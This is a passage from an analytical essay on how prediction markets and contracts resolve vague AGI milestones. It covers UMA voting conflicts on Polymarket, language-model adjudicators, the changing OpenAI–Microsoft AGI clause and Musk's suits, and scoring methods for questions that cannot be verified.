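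Of these disputes, the one with the most money at stake was over the word "permanent". A $345 million Polymarket contract required a permanent end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, and in June 2026 the two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody can observe within a week whether a peace is permanent, so the token holders voting on the outcome could only consider what the governments had promised. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power.

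Naming an outside authority in the rules doesn't always prevent a dispute either. A contract on bitcoin wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, relies on labels from the analytics firm Arkham. The contract entered final review in early December 2026 after people challenged two proposals to resolve it as "yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

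### Do voters rule on their own bets?

Disputes that go to a UMA ruling rose from 79 in October 2025 to 230 in April 2026, according to Market Briefs, and over the past year they involved close to 2,000 contracts and about $5 billion. Polymarket told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts trigger a dispute. These figures can both be true, because Polymarket has a very large number of contracts and people have more reason to dispute the large ones.

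The Journal analyzed public blockchain data and found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, as Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes.

Barron's (2026) found conflicts far more often. It used an AI coding tool to query data on a random sample of 50 votes over four months, and found voters with active bets in 36 of them (72%). The sample's margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and about 20%. The two publications covered different periods and may have linked wallets to traders differently.

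In all 36 cases, the voters Barron's identified had voted for the side they had bet on. Honest voters would often do the same, because someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "no" has a reason to buy "no" shares and then vote "no". Stronger evidence of bias would come from comparing voters with and without bets in the same dispute, or from finding people who changed their public interpretation after they bought shares.

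Polymarket's defense is that voters have to stake tokens and lose some of them for incorrect votes, which makes it costly to vote against a verifiable outcome. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the potential conflicts were too small to matter. Whether that is right depends on how much influence a voter has. Suppose a voter's bet pays *V* if the vote goes one way, switching sides changes the chance of that result by *d*, and voting against the evidence has an expected penalty of *c*. Dishonest voting pays if

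*dV* > *c*

For a small holder, *d* is close to zero, so even a large bet gives little reason to cheat. For one of nine holders who together control half the votes, *d* can be substantial. The penalty also falls on whoever votes with the minority, right or wrong, so a group large enough to determine the result can avoid it. The incentives should therefore work reasonably well when the facts are plain and many people vote, but give much less protection when the wording is vague and a few wallets dominate the vote, as is likely in a dispute over whether a company has announced AGI.

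### Language models as adjudicators

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch measured how accurately language models resolve questions. Their system generated 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, nearly all about politics, economics, law and other current affairs, with outcomes due by the end of December. In January 2026, three AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question independently. One of the three had different instructions from the other two. If they disagreed, a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie.

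The agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. The system's final answers were 436 "yes", 1,058 "no" and five void. An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no" and two answers to questions that the system should have voided.

The researchers put the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above four in 100 because their method starts from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely, which has the effect of adding one error and one correct answer to the sample:

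(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

An accuracy of about 95% is impressive for work that took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, but the researchers had selected questions that were easy to resolve. Their system drafted 14,073 questions, and they kept one only if, among other requirements, an AI reviewer was very certain that an agent could resolve it automatically. A question about whether a system is "unified" enough to be AGI would probably not have passed.

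The expert voided three of the 100 questions, but the system voided only one of them. Without the tiebreaker, the Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An adjudicator that does this might settle an AGI question based on a confidently worded headline.

The agents also had trouble proving that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. A lack of news stories didn't prove that the names hadn't been added, so the agents had to search a database. The Gemini agents got the answer wrong. On a question about road-safety grants, Gemini relied on the "last updated" date on the current government web page. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognized that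 it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period.

Newer models are probably better at searching databases and checking sources, but no improvement in browsing would let them find a company's unpublished test results. There is also a potential conflict of interest, because many AGI questions would be about systems from the companies that make the leading models. Using models from several competing companies would reduce that risk, although different models can make the same mistakes.

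### How the methods compare

On hard questions, these methods usually differ more in expertise than in speed. UMA voters can rule in less than a week, but they must use the evidence available by then, whereas the committee that dates US recessions can wait for a year or more. UMA voters must hold tokens but don't need to know anything about the subject. Metaculus' staff are specialists in forecasting, but not necessarily in AI. A council can include AI researchers, as can the expert panel that verifies AGI under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

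The methods also differ when a question's text and its purpose suggest different answers. Metaculus puts the text first, which makes its rulings more predictable but can keep a question open because of one outdated condition. Manifold's moderators gave weight to what RemNi had intended and what traders had understood, but found that traders had understood different things. Intention is a sensible guide to an ambiguous phrase, but using it to override clear wording penalizes the people who read the question carefully.

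| Method | Speed | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Consistency | Text or intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus staff | No fixed limit | Forecasting; AI knowledge varies | Low | Fairly high: a shared written policy | Text first |
| Metaculus council or author's committee | Depends on the members | Potentially high | Author picks the other two committee members; council members could have ties to AI companies | Low across questions, since each group is separate | Text, with room for judgment |
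| Manifold creator or moderators | A day or less if obvious; up to months if ambiguous | Varies widely | High: both can bet | Low: creators interpret their own markets | Often the creator's intent |
| Kalshi | Potentially the same day for a clear announcement | In-house | Moderate: the company interprets its own contracts | Probably fairly high: one organization decides | Mostly text, where the wording is detailed |
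| Polymarket and UMA | About two hours; four to six days if disputed | No requirement | High: voters can bet, and a few hold most of the votes | Uncertain: the voters can change between disputes | Text, as Polymarket clarifies it |
| Either rival's acknowledgment | Whenever one of them concedes | High in the olympiad case | High, but useful if the loser concedes | One-off | Intent, as the rivals explain it |
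| Language models | Probably minutes | Broad, but weak where evidence is missing | Low, unless the question concerns the model's developer | Two Gemini agents with the same instructions disagreed on 4.7% of questions | Text in principle, but they can overlook rules about sources |

The people best qualified to judge an AI milestone are often those with the most at stake. Many leading researchers work for the companies whose systems they would assess, own shares in them or have publicly predicted when AGI will arrive. A panel that excluded all of them would know less about the systems, but one that includes them has to make its members disclose their interests and explain their votes. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, so traders can't expect them to do either.

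## What happened when a contract depended on the arrival of AGI?

From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights under a contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies changed the test at least twice, then stopped making payments depend on it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever formally declared AGI under the contract, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. But the revisions show how two companies with billions of dollars at stake dealt with a milestone they couldn't define precisely.

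| Terms | What settled the matter | Who could declare AGI | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one | Deadline for a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A one-sentence definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI | Microsoft | None announced |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Apparently still OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft | None reported |
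| October 2025, reaffirmed in February 2026 | An expert panel's verdict | OpenAI, subject to the panel | OpenAI | Microsoft | None announced |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates | Nobody needs to | Neither | Neither | Not needed |

### One sentence and one board

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but it needed a lot of money for computing. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that exclusive rights to the technology would revert to OpenAI once it reached AGI.

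The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported. The wording is almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Reuters points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

Because the definition was so loose, a lot depended on who applied it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that power, according to the *Complaint* (2024) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he had helped to found. Declaring AGI early would have favored OpenAI, because its best technology would have fallen outside Microsoft's license, while any delay would have favored Microsoft.

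People worried about the board's power to declare AGI for opposite reasons. Musk thought the board would declare it too late or never. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from Microsoft and others, and most of its members left. Musk argued that the new members lacked expertise in AI and had "every reason to delay" a finding that would end Microsoft's license. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* describes the opposite risk, that OpenAI could declare AGI almost arbitrarily and shut Microsoft out. Both worries were reasonable, since one side applying a vague definition could err in either direction.

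### A test in dollars

The companies signed another agreement in 2023 and did not disclose it. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes a summary in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The total was about $100 billion.

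This gave Microsoft considerable protection against an early declaration, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until the technology could earn enough to pay investors what they were owed. But it was a poor test for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that an iPhone earns billions without being intelligent applies directly to it. A system could also be as capable as a person at nearly everything and still earn little if competitors with similar systems drove prices down.

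The test might not have been easy to apply, either. If OpenAI had to earn the money first, the recognition lag could have been very long, since even profits of $20 billion a year would have taken five years to reach $100 billion. But the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which could have allowed a much earlier declaration based on a profit forecast. The two companies could have disagreed about that forecast as easily as about intelligence.

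### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still make the declaration but that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. They also reduced what depended on the verdict. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Three other things still depended on AGI:

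- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

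The revenue share was the companies' clearest reason to want different verdicts. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, each month's delay in the verdict would have been worth $500 million to Microsoft. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which would have offset part of its loss from an early verdict. For every $20 OpenAI kept instead of paying Microsoft, Microsoft's stake would have gained about $5.40, leaving Microsoft $14.60 worse off before taxes.

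The payments and the research rights would end on the recognition date, when the panel gave its verdict, not on the event date, when AGI arrived. Metaculus' AGI questions avoid this delay by backdating the answer, but the contract's published terms did not mention backdating. OpenAI could wait as long as it liked before declaring AGI, and the panel had no announced deadline for its verdict. Microsoft apparently could not start the process itself, though it also had little reason to.

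The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the arrangement because the companies had published no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no list of members. It concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. TechRadar welcomed the outside check but also asked who would choose the panel and how it would decide.

The companies came closest to replying on February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and the two companies issued a joint statement about their partnership. They said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). In the statement, they didn't say whether that definition was the sentence from 2019, the profit test or something newer, and they didn't name any panel members.

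Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that claiming an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. This evidently didn't count as a declaration under the contract, since the companies confirmed in February that the revenue share was continuing. Prediction markets that depend on an announcement also have to distinguish remarks from formal claims.

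### Fixed dates

On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced the arrangement again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. That interpretation seems right for the payments, but the companies published only a summary, so the full contract could still mention AGI.

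Under these terms, a declaration of AGI doesn't change what either company pays or receives, so a delay in recognizing AGI does no harm, however long it lasts. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "we're there". Six months earlier, that remark would have raised the question of whether OpenAI still owed Microsoft its 20%, but under the new terms it did not.

### Asking a court to decide

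In a complaint filed on February 29, 2024, Musk asked a California court, rather than OpenAI or Microsoft, to determine that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He asked for the same finding about later models in development, including one that news reports called Q*.

Musk's evidence was mostly test scores. GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

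This was a weak case under the contract's definition. Exam results don't show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and an "incomplete" version of AGI may not be AGI. The court would also have had to explain why it could overrule the board, which by Musk's own account had the power to decide. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

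The court never ruled on the request. Musk dropped the suit without explanation in June 2024, just before a hearing, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. He sued again in federal court that summer. In the new complaint, partly reproduced in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he again asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, and requested the same for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and other next-generation models. The defendants denied that any of these models were AGI.

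The federal case then moved away from AGI. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract with him, because the emails he relied on didn't amount to one (Courthouse News, *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain*, 2025). Only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint reached trial, according to Fortune (2026). The trial centered on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and the judge reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case". The Information observed that AGI was in the background throughout the trial but was hardly discussed directly.

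On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jurors took less than two hours and that Musk said he would appeal. The judge accepted their finding. More than three years after OpenAI released GPT-4, the litigation had not settled whether the model was AGI. By then the answer would have mattered much less to Microsoft, because Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their contract three weeks before the verdict.

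### Did vagueness end the clause, or bargaining power?

Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on part of the risk of events such as hurricanes. Vague terms in early bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved toward easily observed triggers, such as wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, buyers of biotech companies often tie later payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date.

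OpenAI and Microsoft tried both a profit test and a panel. The profit test roughly resembled a wind gauge, but it measured profit rather than AGI. The panel roughly resembled the FDA, but it had no established procedure or record of past decisions. The companies then stopped trying to detect AGI and used fixed dates instead. One would expect this sequence if vagueness was the problem.

However, the definition was just as vague in 2019, so vagueness alone can't explain the timing. Each company's bargaining position had changed. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for converting into a more conventional for-profit company, after nearly a year of negotiations that Fortune said had reportedly caused tension. Microsoft received its 27% stake and rights to models built after AGI. By April 2026 OpenAI had another wealthy partner in Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft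 had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. It then gave up its exclusive license.

The Amazon deal is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI had stopped agreeing to vague milestones. During the negotiations, The Information reported that $35 billion of the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone (The Standard, *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). The filings list two triggers for the remaining investment, a stock market listing and a milestone whose definition is redacted, according to GeekWire. If that milestone is AGI, OpenAI agreed to a new AGI clause two months before it ended the old one, and under the new clause reaching AGI would bring in money rather than end a partner's rights. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that *stop* at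 AGI, and he called AGI a "near-term thing".

That remark suggests another reason for the timing. A vague clause poses little risk while the event seems remote, and Reuters thinks this one was probably an easy concession in 2019. As AGI came to seem closer, each company had more to lose from an unfavorable ruling.

The payment terms alone don't explain why both companies accepted a fixed date. Suppose OpenAI expected the panel to verify AGI in 2028 and Microsoft expected 2035, which would roughly fit their executives' public remarks. With an end date of 2030, OpenAI would pay for two years longer than it expected, and Microsoft would lose five years of expected income. Both would need some other reason to agree. They may have wanted to avoid a fight over the definition of AGI. They may also have agreed because of the rest of the deal, which capped OpenAI's payments, let OpenAI sell through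 any cloud provider, and ended Microsoft's own revenue-share payments. The words "certainty" and "flexibility" in Microsoft's announcement fit either explanation.

Bargaining power probably explains when the terms changed and what each company got. The vagueness of "AGI" better explains why they settled on dates, since the stronger company could have kept an AGI trigger and rewritten it in its own favor. The 2019 clause was supposed to keep AGI out of a commercial license, but under the new terms Microsoft can use any model OpenAI builds through 2032, even if it is AGI.

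## What do late and disputed resolutions do to the forecasts?

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with fixed dates because they only had to agree on when payments would stop. People who want to forecast AGI can't do that, but platforms score or pay them for predicting how a question will officially resolve. Their forecasts therefore depend on the question's wording, adjudicator and deadline as well as on whether they expect AGI to be achieved.

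### From the forecast back to the event

For a yes-or-no question with a deadline, and leaving aside void resolutions, the chance of "yes" is

P(yes) = P(event) × P(recognized in time, given the event) + P(no event) × P(false declaration)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline. If it arrives, they expect the adjudicator to recognize it in time with a probability of 60%. If it doesn't, they see a 5% chance that the adjudicator declares it anyway. Their forecast should be

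0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

A market price near 33% can reflect a 50% belief in AGI. Inferring the belief from the price requires estimating the chances of timely recognition and of a false declaration, and the result is sensitive to both. If the chance of timely recognition is 90% instead of 60%, the same price implies a 32% belief in AGI, and if it is 40%, the implied belief is 79%.

The longer a question runs, the more likely an event is to be recognized before the deadline. If the event is equally likely at any time in a period of *D* months, and recognition always takes *L* months, the chance of timely recognition is (*D* − *L*)/*D*. With a lag of 7.3 months, the average for the committee that dates US recessions to announce a peak, the chance is 39% for a one-year question and 88% for a five-year one. Manifold's market on weak AGI was exposed to this lag because it required the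 experts' retrospective verdict by the same deadline as the event. Metaculus largely avoids the problem on date questions, which ask when a system met the criteria even if staff decide later, so the event only has to be recognized eventually.

False declarations account for only about 8% of the "yes" outcomes in the example (0.025 out of 0.325), but the share could be much larger. Manifold has a thinly traded market on whether Metaculus' harder AGI question is too weak. If the market's price is right, about three-quarters of that question's "yes" outcomes would be false by the market creator's standard.

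### Money tied up for years

Prices on distant questions also reflect what traders could earn elsewhere. *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a price should equal the probability discounted at the interest rate for the time until the market closes. At 4% a year, a 50% chance of a dollar in five years is worth 41 cents today.

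That doesn't fully explain the price, because a "no" share in the same market would also be worth 41 cents. *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately* explains that anyone can exchange a pair of "yes" and "no" shares for a dollar, so the two prices have to add up to a dollar. If traders hold their shares until settlement and earn no interest, none gains by buying either side while "yes" costs between 41 and 59 cents, so the price can settle anywhere in that range.

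The effect can be severe for unlikely events. On the same assumptions, "yes" on an event with a 1% chance could trade at almost 19 cents before buying "no" became a good investment. In the post's analogy, buying "no" is like lending Polymarket money for five years, which a skeptic may not want to do.

Demand for cash can therefore move a price even if nobody's beliefs change. In June 2024, Polymarket's price gave Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, although the true chance was closer to 1%, according to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* Betting against the Democrats offered a fairly safe annualized return of 16%, but traders passed it up because, according to the post, they wanted cash for other election bets.

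Interest payments reduce this distortion. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* reports that Kalshi decided to pay interest on customers' money, including money in open contracts. Polymarket has offered a 4% annualized reward for holding shares in certain markets.

Traders can also sell before a question resolves. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical trader who buys a share in a century-long question about global temperature for 50 cents and sells it for 80 cents ten years later, once others have seen enough warming to agree. This works only if information arrives gradually, as evidence about AI capabilities does. It doesn't help with a ruling on whether a system is "unified" enough to count, which arrives all at once.

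Interest doesn't help if the event changes what money is worth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who is asked how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. The employee will be paid for accuracy only if the firm survives, so the best answer is zero. Similarly, a trader who expects AGI to cause a catastrophe, or to make everyone rich, has little reason to buy "yes".

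### Forecasters who answer the title

Some forecasters answer a question's title and ignore its criteria. They would learn to read the criteria if the question resolved quickly, but they may never learn this if it stays open for decades.

When some forecasters go by a question's title and others by its resolution criteria, the published number depends on how the platform combines their forecasts. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose 60 people go by the criteria and forecast 20%, while 40 go by the title and forecast 60%. Ignoring recency, the median is 20%. If 20 people who go by the criteria withdraw and 20 more who go by the title join, the median rises to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. A sudden shift after a famous product launch might therefore partly reflect a change in who is forecasting.

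### Track records built from settled questions

Forecasters can be scored only on questions that have resolved, and those are not a random sample. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve yes early but can't resolve no until 2030. Suppose a platform asks 100 similar questions about AI with 2035 deadlines, and half will eventually resolve yes. If 20 have resolved by 2028, all 20 will be "yes". Someone who forecast 95% on every question would score very well on those 20 but turn out to be wrong about half of the full 100.

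*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an early study using data from 259 AI questions, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. It used the forecast that stood a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid rewarding obvious answers given near the end. This sensible choice couldn't correct for the questions still open, and milestones that people recognize late are especially likely to be among them.

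A related mistake is to measure accuracy a fixed time before settlement. *Election eve methodology* points out that "one day before resolution" is not one day before the event, and that the gap differs between Polymarket and Kalshi. The gap is usually hours or days for elections, but if an AI milestone takes six months to be recognized, a price from the day before settlement could look very accurate without being a prediction, because it was set months after the event.

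Even an unbiased record would need to be long, because it takes around 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so people have to judge AGI forecasters by their accuracy on other questions that resolve sooner, and those may require different skills.

### Forecasts made between the event and its recognition

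Suppose a company announces a system in March, and an adjudicator rules in September that the system had met the criteria in March. Platforms then have to decide whether forecasts made in August count.

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open closes questions by the date of the event, not the date of the news reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. If it keeps a question open to confirm the outcome, it later backdates the closing to the date of the event and scores only forecasts made through the day before.

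This prevents people from earning easy points after the event, but it gives them a strange incentive during a dispute. Suppose that in August a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a system has already crossed the threshold. If none has, they see a 10% chance of a crossing before the deadline. Assuming that the adjudicator will get it right, their probability of "yes" is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

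The August forecast will count only if no system had crossed the threshold by then, so the forecaster's best strategy is to report about 10%. The published forecast would then leave out the chance that the milestone has already happened, which is what people most want to know during a dispute.

Backdating also distorts forecasts made before the event. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better, and averages a forecaster's daily scores up to the closing date. An early "yes" shortens that period, so each early forecast counts for more. Consider a two-year question about an event that has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance at the end of the second. The true chance of "yes" is 36%. The first year's forecast determines the whole score if the event comes early, and half of it otherwise, so the forecast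 with the best expected score is

(0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × ½) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) ≈ 47%

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. To keep its scores proper, Metaculus fixes the weight of each day in advance and gives a score of zero to the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close. With these rules, the best forecast in the two-year example is 36%. For the same reason, Metaculus allows backdated closing only if the outcome doesn't depend on the timing, such as whether a rocket launch with an uncertain date will succeed.

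Metaculus staff can move a question's closing time back to when the answer was still uncertain. In a disputed AI case, they might choose any time up to the ruling, so forecasters can't be sure which of their forecasts will count.

Counting the remaining days as zero can also make the rewards very small. If Anthony's question about weakly general AI, which runs from 2020 to 2200, resolves to September 2027, only about 4% of that period will be scored. Honest forecasts would still earn the best expected score, but forecasters would gain little by working hard on them.

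In prediction markets, by contrast, someone who buys "yes" in August gets the full payout if the September ruling is "yes", so prices do include the chance that the event has already happened. But the trader profits by predicting the adjudicator's ruling, whether or not that ruling is right.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score forecasts without waiting for an answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed asking good forecasters to predict one another:

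1. The organizer recruits people with strong track records and divides them into separate teams.
2. Each person forecasts the median answer of the other team.
3. The organizer pays each person more the closer they come to that median.

If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that team's answer is to research the question too. But easier strategies can also succeed. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If the prize depends only on agreement, each of these shared answers is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize.

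To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. They also want large teams, so that private information is likely to reach both sides. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with an AI company's confidential test results, which outsiders can't find.

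In the first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could earn bonuses for accuracy. A second group, in the reciprocal scoring condition, could earn bonuses for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy bonuses, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than accuracy bonuses.

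These results are encouraging, but Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters rather than a group like their own. They may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have given them a better reason to look for it. Two groups of AI forecasters who doubt each other's judgment might behave differently.

The second experiment shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies' effects similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths without a new policy was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. In fact, about 379,000 people died in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

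Forecasters paid for accuracy might have made the same mistake, and other projections for 2020 were similar. Still, if nobody had been able to count the deaths, the teams' agreement would have looked like a reason to trust both numbers. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterward admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

### Peer prediction

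Peer prediction asks people for their own judgment and uses it to predict what somebody else will report. Suppose several examiners privately test whether a system meets a standard. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that it does, and each test gives the right result 80% of the time. An examiner who sees a pass should expect another examiner to see one with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

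The organizer scores each examiner's report as a forecast of whether a randomly chosen colleague will report "pass". A report of "pass" counts as a 68% forecast, and a report of "fail" counts as a 32% forecast. If the others are honest, an examiner gets the best expected score by being honest too. For an examiner who has seen a pass, the expected squared error is 0.22 for reporting "pass" and 0.35 for reporting "fail".

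However, examiners who all report "pass" regardless of their results have a squared error of only 0.10, so they can score better by agreeing to lie than by reporting honestly. The method also requires the organizer to know what each examiner believes at the start and how they would update. That would be hard to establish for AGI, because experts disagree about both the evidence and the definition.

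In a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The organizer doesn't have to know their starting beliefs but needs a large group, and participants could still collude.

Lehmann's review of more than 25 such methods concludes that organizations should not adopt them yet. In one experiment it describes, online participants repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy and honesty required no work, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Experiments on the truth serum have had more positive results, but most of them tested the effect of simply telling people that honesty will maximize their reward.

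### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles on its own last forecast:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and report a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The organizer pays each earlier forecaster for moving the probability closer to the final forecast. The last few get a flat fee, because their own reports could influence the final forecast too much.

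If a forecaster changes the market's probability of "yes" from *p* to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is proportional to

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 units if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.06 if it ends at 40%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and everyone earns zero, so colluding this way pays less than forecasting honestly.

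The idea is that the last forecaster has seen the most information and can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by being the only one to lie. The proof requires five assumptions:

- Forecasters are fully rational, indifferent to risk, and know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs.
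- Different pieces of private information lead to different forecasts.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information doesn't help predict another's.
- Each person's information is at least somewhat useful, but never decisive.

The assumption that forecasters have independent information would probably fail for AI forecasters, because they read many of the same benchmark results and essays. If a popular benchmark overstates what models can do, the last forecaster may have seen more reports of the same mistake. The researchers did not test their market on people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

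### Does rewarding agreement matter?

The objection that these methods reward agreement rather than truth is strongest when a few people know something that others don't. In Lehmann's example, two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher who knows about an unusual weakness in a model might leave it out of a forecast.

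The objection is weaker when the disagreement is only about where to draw a vague boundary. If experts agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI, there may be no further fact to score forecasts against. Predicting their eventual agreement is then useful because it is close to predicting recognition, but it doesn't replace finding out what the system can do.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using these methods alongside accuracy scores. They argue that this would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Organizers could also check a random sample of questions thoroughly. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when verification is unlikely, as long as it is possible.

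### Which uses of AI forecasts survive
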